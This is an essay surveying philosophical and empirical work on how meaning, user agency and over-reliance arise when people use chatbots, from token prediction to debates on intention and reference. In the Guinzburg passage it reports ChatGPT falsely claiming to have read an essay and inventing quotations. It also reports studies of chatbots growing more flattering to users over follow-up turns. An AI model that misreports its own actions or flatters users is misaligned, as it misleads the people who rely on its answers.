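# Whether users and language models make meaning together, and what follows for user agency and over-reliance

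## Meaning, agency and reliance when a person uses a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, look up facts and work out what other people meant. In all these uses, some of the words come from the person and some from the program. Scholars disagree about whether the meaning of the resulting text comes from the person, the model, or the exchange between them. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who adopts a model's wording, or its interpretation of a situation, may end up with beliefs and plans that they would not defend if they thought them through.

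### How a model produces an answer

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

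Language models answer questions in the same way. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, so "Charles" is a probable continuation of "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?". Developers strengthen this tendency with further training on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgements of which of two answers is better.

A language model usually receives more text than the user typed. The company that runs a chatbot writes system instructions, which the software places ahead of the user's words without showing them to the user. Those for Claude run to thousands of tokens. Some chatbots also add stored notes from earlier conversations. Then comes the conversation so far, including the model's own replies and the user's latest message. A long conversation may not fit in the space available. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes a system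 that drops the oldest turns but always keeps the system instructions, so the model still receives the developer's instructions after the user's early messages have been removed.

Write *s* for the system instructions, *m* for any stored memory, *h* for the conversation so far, and *y* for an answer of *T* tokens, counting the end marker. The probability of the whole answer is then

$$P(y \mid s, m, h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid s, m, h, y_{<t})$$

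The symbol ∏ means multiply, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens already produced. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives the same equation with one symbol for the whole prompt.

The user's words are part of *h*, which appears in every factor of the product, so they are an input to every token of the answer. Different wording can change any of the factors, and because each token is an input to the ones after it, an early change can affect the rest of the answer.

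The formula doesn't specify how large the effect is. Rewording a prompt may barely change the probabilities, and the function *P* comes from training, over which the individual user has had almost no influence. Chance also affects the output, so at ordinary settings the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the top candidate's probability from 0.44 to 0.95.

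### Four things that "meaning" can name

Suppose a friend texts, "Fine, do what you want". The message's conventional word meaning is what the words mean in English, which is assent followed by permission. Speaker meaning is what the friend intended to convey, which might be real indifference or hurt. Uptake is a reader taking the text to mean something, rightly or wrongly, and acting or reasoning on it. The message also has significance for the reader's life. It may be a passing irritation, or the point at which a long friendship starts to go bad.

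Different kinds of meaning can easily diverge in a friend's message. The words keep their dictionary sense whatever the friend intended, a reader can misjudge the intention, and two people who agree that the friend was hurt can disagree about how much it matters. When a model writes "Your friend sounds hurt", the sentence has an ordinary English sense that a user can understand, but philosophers dispute whether it also has speaker meaning, which is what a speaker intends to convey.

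Part of that dispute is older than computers. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, places it in the history of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Schleiermacher and Dilthey, two of its founders, treated what the author meant as a central question, while later writers gave more weight to the reader's situation and to meanings beyond what anyone intended. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that the current debate conflates several issues. He separates whether a model's outputs are meaningful uses of language from questions about intelligence, consciousness and speech acts such as asserting or promising.

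### Shaping, deciding and relying

Two sides co-construct meaning when both shape what their exchange conveys and how it is understood. In *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, Ximenes (2026) argues that chatbot disclaimers mislead users by telling them to verify the output as though they were outside auditors, when their own messages and history helped produce it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the formula supports its claim that users' messages and history help produce the output. However, the formula covers only the effect of the user's words on the answer. Co-construction also requires that the answer shape what the user goes on to think or say, and only observing users can establish that.

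Interpretive authority is the right to decide what a text or situation means and to reject other readings. It differs from skill at interpreting. A counsellor may understand a message from the user's friend better than the user does and still have no right to decide what the friendship is worth to the user.

User agency is a user's actual capacity to form beliefs, judgements and plans that they would endorse on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use a related notion, disempowerment, which is easier to look for in transcripts. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Agency, by contrast, is a capacity that lasts beyond any one situation. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how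 to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered, and that deferring to another's judgement is harmless so long as it does not distort beliefs, values or actions.

A user's sense of control can persist when their actual agency has shrunk. A person who changes three words in a chatbot's draft may feel that they wrote the message. Users' own judgments are therefore an uncertain guide to their agency. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. A thumbs-up records approval rather than a feeling of control, but the result is a reason not to infer agency from satisfaction.

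Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong or does not fit the user's purpose. This can happen with a single question, and heavy users can avoid it by catching the model's mistakes. Razeghi connects over-reliance with earlier research on automation, which distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept bad advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act or check because the system did not prompt them to.

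### A friend's message, from prompt to reply

A user tells a friend that they would rather spend Saturday with other people. The friend replies, "Fine, do what you want." The user pastes the reply into a chatbot and asks what it means.

The user chooses a reading before the model responds. Someone who asks "Why is my friend being so passive-aggressive?" has nearly settled on an interpretation, whereas "What does this mean?" leaves it fairly open. The user also decides what to leave out, such as how the friend usually writes. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of framing by sending three commercial models 24 short prompts about unclear situations in March 2025, half written in the first person and half in the third. The answers built up the narrator's own hypothesis in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases. This difference is suggestive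 at best, because the numbers are small, the paired situations were comparable but not identical, and one author did the coding.

The company that runs the chatbot has already decided, for all its users, how it should answer. The company might have used system instructions to request a direct answer, or several possible readings side by side. Neither the user nor the friend is likely to have seen those instructions.

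Then the model answers, "It sounds like your friend is annoyed." Just before "annoyed", it may also have given "tired" or "hurt" a high probability. Once "annoyed" is in the text, every later token depends on it, and the rest of the answer will tend to explain the annoyance and suggest how to deal with it. The text now favours one reading, although nobody at the company picked it and the user has not yet accepted it. Whether the model chose that reading in any real sense is disputed.

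Yuan and colleagues found that only 9 of 72 model answers kept the ambiguity open. Their criterion was strict, since an answer failed if it recommended a step that presupposed one reading, even in cautious language. Only 29 of the 72 resolved the situation into a single account. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes a short exchange in which "drop" could be a request to share a backstory or to leave it out. Both model answers it discusses settled on one intention and one emotional attitude.

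In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight other models on 604 invented social episodes and got more tentative answers. In their first answers, the models mostly gave neutral explanations, framed them as possibilities, and seldom expressed high certainty. The two studies used different models and scoring, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But Fong and colleagues began by asking for a numbered list of plausible explanations, which probably accounts for some of the caution. A user who wants several readings of the friend's message may do better to ask for several.

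After reading the answer, the user chooses again whether to accept it, reject it or ask once more. Asking again can change the answer, even when the user adds no new evidence. Fong and colleagues scripted three follow-up questions that added no evidence about the event. They scored each interpretation −1, 0 or +1 for how favourably it portrayed the narrator, weighted the score by one third, two thirds or one according to the certainty of the wording, and averaged the results. The average rose from +3.8 per cent in the first turn to +17.7 per cent in the fourth, with a dip in between. When they asked the final question without the preceding dialogue, the answers were less certain and less favourable to the narrator. A user who treats the fourth answer as independent confirmation of the first overlooks how their own follow-up questions helped produce it.

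What users disclose about themselves also affects the answers. When the scripted narrator mentioned symptoms of depression, negative explanations in the first answer rose from about 30 to 39 per cent, while positive interpretations of the narrator rose from about 18 to 21 per cent. In the example of the friend's message, the answer would shift towards "your friend may be pulling away, and you did nothing wrong". Another language model scored all these answers, and no real users took part, so the study does not show whether anyone would have believed them.

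The user then has to choose how to reply to the friend. They can write "I'm sorry, I can tell you're upset" if they think the friend is upset, or "Great, see you Sunday!" if they think the friend is fine. If they don't want to act on either reading, they can ask "Are you really fine with it?", since only the friend knows. If the chatbot drafts the reply, the user still chooses by sending it, though perhaps with less thought.

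There is some evidence that this part of the exchange carries risk. Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, about 8 per cent, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Where the risk was of distorted beliefs, the most common subject was what a third person thought or felt. A few users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told Claude they regretted it, in phrases like "it wasn't me". Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

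Finally, the friend reads and interprets the reply, possibly without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Suppose the friend writes back, "I wasn't annoyed, I was getting on a bus." The friend has far more authority than the user or the chatbot on what their own message was meant to convey. If the user apologised because the chatbot said the friend was annoyed, they followed a wrong answer, which is over-reliance. If the friend had really been annoyed, the same trust on the same thin evidence would have turned out well by luck, and the definition would not count it as over-reliance. The user and the friend still have to work out what the episode means for their friendship.

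### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse three questions: whether the model means anything by its words, whether it influences what the user means, and who should decide what the message or answer means. An answer to one does not settle the others. Something can influence a person without meaning anything, as when someone tosses a coin to decide whether to leave a party. If a model did mean what it produced, a user could still ignore it, and giving sincere advice does not entitle an adviser to make another person's decisions. Proof of strong influence would not show who should decide either, since novels and teachers also influence people. An answer to one question can still supply a premise for another. Someone who thinks that models mean nothing has a reason to hold people responsible for what models produce, but would still need to argue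 that responsibility requires meaning.

There are three competing views of where the meaning comes from. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a model's output acquires meaning only when people take it up and assess it, and that responsibility stays with them. Grindrod represents the opposing view that a model's words have meaning of their own because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. Ximenes is close to a third view, that user and model make meaning together over the course of the exchange and that neither side's contribution alone accounts for it.

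## The view that only people supply the meaning

Those who think that only people supply the meaning can accept that a chatbot's answer is useful and may change the reader's mind. But they have to explain what the text lacks before a person interprets it, and their explanations differ considerably.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Many later writers start from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Write *E* for the expressions of a language and *I* for communicative intents, which are the things people want to get across by using them. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

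$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and intents. It contains the pair (*e*, *i*) whenever someone can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*, and understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. Both relations connect words to something outside language, so a system that learns only from form, the words themselves, receives only the expressions. They conclude that such a system cannot learn either relation, however much text it gets.

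Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A may well accept the reply. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't send a useful answer. Bender and Koller think A supplied all the meaning in the catapult reply. She assumed that anyone who sends English sentences has something to convey, and she interpreted the reply on that assumption.

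They also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they typed the bear message into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in reply. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, because they allow that a system might learn some meaning from additional data, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Companies now train chatbots on people's judgements of answers, and often on images too, so the 2020 argument has limited force against the products people use today, and a sceptic about those products needs an argument that doesn't depend on what the training data left out.

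### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. The second is that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind. They conclude that a model's sentence has neither speaker meaning nor its ordinary English sense.

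Their first cases involve ambiguity. In one, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," because she has mistaken a shape for the flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, though they offer no survey. If that judgement is right, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it the other way and their reading would have made her sentence true.

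Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the likeliest reading is that Maya was wearing her own glasses, but a listener who knows that Sita needs red glasses to see far away will probably think Sita was wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can settle which reading is right. If a model with no intentions outputs the same two sentences, nothing settles it. Both women are mentioned in the text, so it doesn't help to say that a model cannot point at things and its pronouns must therefore refer to someone already mentioned. Grindrod notes that philosophers disagree about whether intentions fix the reference of words like "that". But the rival theories often appeal to features of the situation to which models have little access, so rejecting the role of intentions would not automatically show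 that the model's pronouns refer to anyone.

Many sentences contain no such puzzle, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further argument to cover them. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them a meaning in English, but conventions are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. People communicate only if they converge on one interpretation, so something must determine which conventions apply when Sita says "There is something in the boot." Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that her intention does this, and that the same is true for every word, because any word could have belonged to a different language. On their view, the intention can be implicit, so speakers don't have to think about conventions as they talk. Sita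 may say "bat" simply because she is thinking about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. The software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to units of meaning, and training adjusts the model to predict the next token. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans. The authors' best argument is a thought experiment about a community whose language has the same sentences and statistical patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same internal settings as one trained on English and would produce the same outputs. The authors infer that the outputs depend on the statistics of the text and not on what it means.

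They also make a weaker supporting claim, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the vector the model starts with. As the model processes a sentence, it changes each word's vector based on the surrounding words, so the later vectors for the two kinds of bat differ. A vector that tracks the sense of a word is still not an intention to convey that sense, so the premise can still hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots like people, likewise finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality that people attribute to them, which is a more cautious claim than that they cannot have it.

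Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people find language models' outputs meaningful and learn from them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. In their version, Sita can read the trail even if she knows how it got there. She in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and they call the meaning she gives it "ersatz".

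The pretence can be useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading answers the question and because it is more likely to teach them something. They may well gain knowledge this way, though not from testimony, since nobody has told them anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how the reader gains it. On their account, a reader who took "bat" to mean sports equipment would have chosen poorly but would not have misunderstood the chatbot.

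The comparison with the ant is limited because the ant's trail matches English by accident, whereas developers train a model on text that people wrote to communicate. That training probably explains why reading chatbot output as English works so reliably, and critics of the argument emphasize it.

### Whether every use of a word needs an intention

The case of the bat in the window shows, at most, that a speaker's intention can override the reading that everyone else finds natural. It doesn't show that a word means nothing without such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that intentions have limits. Sita cannot use "boot" for the luggage space of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they would understand her. So the setting already excludes some meanings. If a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in reply to a question in English,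 the setting seems to leave only one possible meaning, and it is hard to see what an intention would add.

They would probably answer that a setting can narrow the options but cannot by itself make a string of characters English. That may be true, but not every use of a word might need an intention behind it. Koch argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a speaker adding a name to their vocabulary must intend to use it for whatever it already referred to. Later uses require only that the speaker has no conflicting intention. If models have no intentions, they meet the second requirement but still need a substitute for the first. Theories of reference offer some substitutes. For example, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) appeals to a word's history of use. Stone and Stojnić (2026) go further in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* and deny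 that a model needs any intentions for its output to be meaningful. They observe that even people sometimes produce words that depart from what they have in mind.

The general conclusion therefore depends on a debatable step about how anyone comes to be speaking English. Without that step, the argument supports only the weaker claim that a model's output is indeterminate wherever the words and the setting leave several readings open. That would still matter a good deal for personal advice, which is full of pronouns and loose comparisons. If a user asks about a quarrel between two women and the model answers, "She probably felt that she had let her down", there may be no fact about which woman each pronoun refers to.

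### Whether the prompt can fix the reference

Most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples are sentences without a preceding question, whereas a chatbot's sentences nearly always follow a prompt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge this only once, when discussing Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. He is tall for his age but short for a human being. They say that if a model outputs "Malik is quite tall", the comparison is indeterminate, unless the output is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". This exception is large, but they do not develop it. If Malik's babysitter asks whether he is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the comparison.

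The same could hold for names. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay by a philosopher called Samuel, describes an e-mail account he shares with his son, also called Samuel. Their bank's software sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Who filled in the form determines which of them each message is for, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. Similarly, when a user pastes in a friend's text message and the chatbot's answer contains the words "your friend", the user has arguably determined which friend that is.

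The bank's program copies a stored name unchanged. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book keeps the book's meaning, but only because the machine preserves what the author wrote. A language model, however, composes new sentences and can confuse two people in a long conversation, so a prompt fixes the reference only where the model keeps the people distinct. A prompt also does little to settle the meaning of words the model introduces, such as "resentful". The essay on names explains how chatbots refer by appealing to the designers, who built the system to give true and relevant answers, rather than to prompts.

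If prompts do fix some references, the outputs are not entirely meaningless, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is too strong. The broader view that only people supply the meaning could still be true, because the user would be supplying it.

### Fenoglio's asymmetric communication

Fenoglio defends the broader view without a theory of what fixes reference, focusing instead on who can be held to what appears in a conversation. He argues that communication with a model is asymmetric because only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and the practical standing of an output, such as whether it counts as a reason or as evidence, depends on human uptake.

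He assembles this account from four thinkers. One is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom he takes the idea that words get their meaning from their role in shared activities, or "language games", where people can correct one another. A machine that outputs the right sums is not yet following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can call a result a mistake.

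The sociologist Niklas Luhmann divides communication into three selections: something to report, a way of expressing it, and the receiver's understanding. Communication takes place only when the third occurs, and that understanding need not match what the sender intended. The theory therefore allows for a sender without a mind, and Elena Esposito, also a sociologist, applied it to algorithms. *Answer engines and other communication partners* contrasts chatbots with search engines. People use a search engine to communicate with whoever wrote the pages it finds, but they communicate with the chatbot itself, since often no person has ever formulated its answer. The answer becomes meaningful to users, although the chatbot understands none of it.

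Luhmann and Esposito explain how a model's output can enter a conversation, but not why some outputs count as correct or justified. Fenoglio turns to the philosopher Robert Brandom to explain this. Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and that other people keep score of the speaker's commitments and whether the speaker is entitled to them. Fenoglio argues that only the human keeps score in a conversation with a chatbot.

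The argument depends mostly on Brandom's contribution. The condition about uptake would not by itself set models apart, because on Luhmann's account an unread letter also fails as communication. Unlike a model, the person who wrote the letter has already committed themselves to what it says, and others can challenge them about it.

Fenoglio's argument is also hard to reconcile with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. In their example, Sita's private intention determines what she said, even though everyone present understands her differently. For Luhmann, private intentions never enter communication. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nobody can understand a chatbot's output, if understanding means converging on what its producer meant, whereas Fenoglio holds that communication with a chatbot really takes place. Both arguments hold that people supply the meaning, but anyone who wants to combine them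 must first decide what determines meaning between two people.

### Conditions that no experiment can test

Fenoglio calls his conditions structural and says they hold however capable a model becomes. A better model produces more persuasive text, which makes the conditions easier to forget but does not change them. This protects his view from the common objection that a system must mean what it outputs because it performs impressively. Researchers have found, for example, that some models can partly predict their own behaviour and describe tendencies they acquired in training. Fenoglio accepts these findings but replies that an accurate self-report is not a commitment. Having a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Bender and Koller, by contrast, made a prediction that a test could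 contradict.

If no experiment can count against the three conditions, none can count in their favour. A chatbot that invents a quotation doesn't support Fenoglio's account, because he would describe a chatbot that never made mistakes in the same way. His account also doesn't predict how often users will catch errors, or whether they will change their minds. Readers have to judge it as a description of human practices, by asking whether only people correct, answer for and give standing to what models produce.

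The claim about correctness looks weakest on that test. Programmers often set up automatic checks that reject faulty code before anyone has looked at it. Fenoglio considers a similar case, in which models exchange messages with each other, and replies that human assessment still comes at some later stage. This reply saves the condition only by allowing the human receiver to be any number of steps removed, and we can then learn little from it about what happens in a particular exchange. He also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice of making and assessing commitments. The conditions therefore depend on human arrangements rather than on capability, so a change in the law might be relevant to them, but a performance test could not.

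### Full responsibility under strong influence

If only people supply the meaning, a user has to interpret a chatbot's answers alone. A friend who sent a text message can correct the user's reading of it with authority, but if a chatbot outputs "That isn't what I meant", the user just has more text to interpret. The user has to decide what an answer means, whether it is right and what to do about it, and not having written it is no excuse. Razeghi draws a similar practical lesson, treating outputs as candidate readings for people to assess.

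On this view, others besides the user can be to blame when something goes wrong. Fenoglio says that "human users and institutions" have a duty to check and interpret outputs, and that those who design, authorise and deploy the systems are also accountable. A company that writes hidden instructions for its chatbot is accountable for them, but it isn't present when the user reads the reply, so the user still has to interpret it.

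A model can have considerable influence even if only people supply the meaning. A supplied all the meaning in the octopus's messages, but they could still have led her to build a useless catapult. Fenoglio expects algorithms to surprise people and to redirect and reframe their thinking.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a case that shows how strong the influence can be. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It generated praise for one essay as "stunning" without having retrieved it, and later generated an assurance that it was reading every word. Stone and Stojnić take such cases as evidence that the output has meaning, since otherwise nobody could call it false. A sceptic can reply that the falsehood lay in the meaning that Guinzburg reasonably gave to the text. On either account, the text misrepresented what the program had done. Guinzburg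 discovered this when the output quoted lines she had never written, which she could recognise as invented because she knew her own essays. People often consult chatbots about things they don't know, and then they have much less to check the answer against.

Fenoglio argues that, with the same model, an experienced developer gets code that others can maintain, while a novice gets code that looks right but fails on inspection. They bear the same responsibility, but the novice is much less able to meet it, and more persuasive models will probably widen this gap. So a user can be fully responsible for a belief yet have had little control over how they came to hold it. Fenoglio sees a role for guardrails, which are limits that companies can choose to place on a chatbot's output, because they reduce readers' misplaced trust and distorted judgement.

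## The view that a model's words have meaning of their own

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Aristotle taught Alexander the Great" and the user closes the window before reading it. Fenoglio holds that no communication has taken place. Other philosophers hold that the sentence is already about Aristotle, because the name referred to him long before any program produced it. Many of them rely on semantic externalism, the theory that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

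### How a word reaches someone the speaker never met

People today can talk about Aristotle even though none of them has met him. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that they can do this because someone gave Aristotle his name, others picked it up, and speakers passed it on to the present day. On his account, people refer to Aristotle even when much of what they believe about him is wrong. An older explanation was that each speaker refers to whoever fits the information they have in mind.

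In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a logic student called Luke. The only sentence Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend. If "Peano" in his text referred to whoever fits his beliefs, he would be talking about Gödel and the text would be true. Most people would say that the text is about Peano and is false, so the history of the name must outweigh Luke's beliefs in determining whom it refers to.

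Hilary Putnam made a similar case for ordinary nouns. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one of them who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has said something false, because "beech" still means what tree experts use it for. Putnam also imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves just like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and people on Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each group's word would have referred to the liquid on its own planet.

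### From Luke to a language model

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained on text receives only the forms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms come with a history. The people who wrote "Peano" in the training text belonged to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and that remains true even if the model, like Luke, can't trace the history. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn how words relate to the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words do relate to the world.

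They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with nothing but a text screen. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer to things he has never perceived. The case is good evidence that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it. But Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to get out, so the case is weaker evidence about a system that may want nothing.

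Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. They count its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Their argument would therefore support the claim that a model's output has conventional word meaning, but not that it has speaker meaning.

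Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already applied externalism to AI systems that don't produce sentences. In their example, a bank's program gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections between artificial neurons, but this doesn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this to examining a coin's atoms to find out why it has value. A coin has value because of how people use it, and they argue that an output likewise has content because of the system's history and its place among people. They add that existing externalist theories rely too heavily on features peculiar to humans, such as our evolutionary past, and must be generalised to apply to machines.

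They propose that a system can use a name to denote whatever was the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, a chatbot that gives some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a rule that ties each name permanently to one bearer, but less so if the conversation can also help fix the reference, as a prompt arguably does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection is harder to answer. Most effects do not represent anything, so an externalist has to explain why a model's output is about Peano and not merely a distant result of his having lived.

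### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke, like Koch, thinks that someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its existing reference. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. If models can't form such an intention, the names in their outputs may never inherit their reference from earlier uses.

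Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of the condition. The stronger version requires speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, and Luke's case refutes it. The weaker version requires only an implicit intention to go along with their community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for young children, who use names successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even an implicit intention requires concepts. A person who knows of Peano and also has an aardvark called Peano has two concepts, and what she says when she uses the name depends on which concept led her to speak. They argue that nothing in a model plays the role of these concepts.

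The aardvark example shows only that a new intention can break a chain of use, and a program without intentions cannot break it that way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several accounts of how a name could keep its reference without an intention to preserve it. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, whose role was to keep use continuous, because developers build the model to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement of an intention and holds that mechanical repetition can pass a name on. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model's output inherits its meaning from the human text it was trained on.

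Inheritance can't explain the meaning of names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem to introduce such names, for instance for parts of a picture they have made from keyboard characters. A chatbot giving personal advice could do the same if it started to call a friend's cancelled plans "the Saturday pattern". Each word has an established sense in English, but those senses don't settle which cancellations the label covers. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if attributing beliefs and intentions to a model is the most workable way to explain its behaviour, then the model has them. This concedes a lot, because the view was meant to explain the meaning of a model's words without assuming that the model has a mind.

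### Theories of words and theories of minds

Grindrod thinks much of the debate has started from the wrong theories. Philosophers have tended to ask whether a model meets the conditions for having meaningful mental states. One common condition is that a state must have the function of dealing with something in the world, as a frog's brain has the function of catching flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire such a function when developers train it further on people's judgements of whether its answers are true. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when GPT-3 was already impressive without it. His objection is weaker now that developers give the most advanced models additional training in reasoning, as Millière and Buckner describe. The stage that makes a model fluent also needn't be the one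 that connects its words to the world.

Grindrod's positive argument doesn't depend on this point. He adapts two theories of what it takes to use a word in an existing language. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the person named and can add information about them. Consumers rely on what the producers have passed on, as everyone alive now does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name it uses, so its words have meaning, but only because other speakers keep the language connected to the world.

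The second theory is Ruth Millikan's. On this theory, words and sentence forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word has meaning if this function helps explain why someone or something reproduced the word on that occasion. The ant's accidental trail fails this test. Grindrod thinks a language model passes it, because training makes the model sensitive to whatever led people to use a word where they did. He thinks a very simple program, which picks each word by looking only at the previous one, would fail, but he doesn't say where the line between the two falls.

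Both adaptations have trouble with ambiguity. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several practices they were using. Grindrod drops that requirement, so his account is more convincing for "Aristotle" than for "She probably felt that she had let her down." But he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes later in a conversation can settle what an earlier word referred to. If so, the user's next message might help determine what the chatbot's last one meant.

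### The argument that models are full agents

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further than the claim that a model's words have meaning. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, has beliefs and desires, and plans. They set consciousness aside.

Cappelen and Dever begin with what they regard as plain observations. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. If it names the wrong author for a book and the user corrects it, it acknowledges the mistake. In their view, people can see this without a theory of understanding, just as people can see that a robot is walking without a theory of walking.

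The next step links these abilities to others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and believes what it knows. Answering a question is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit the questions can reason. Someone who accepts the observations and all the links must conclude that the model is an agent.

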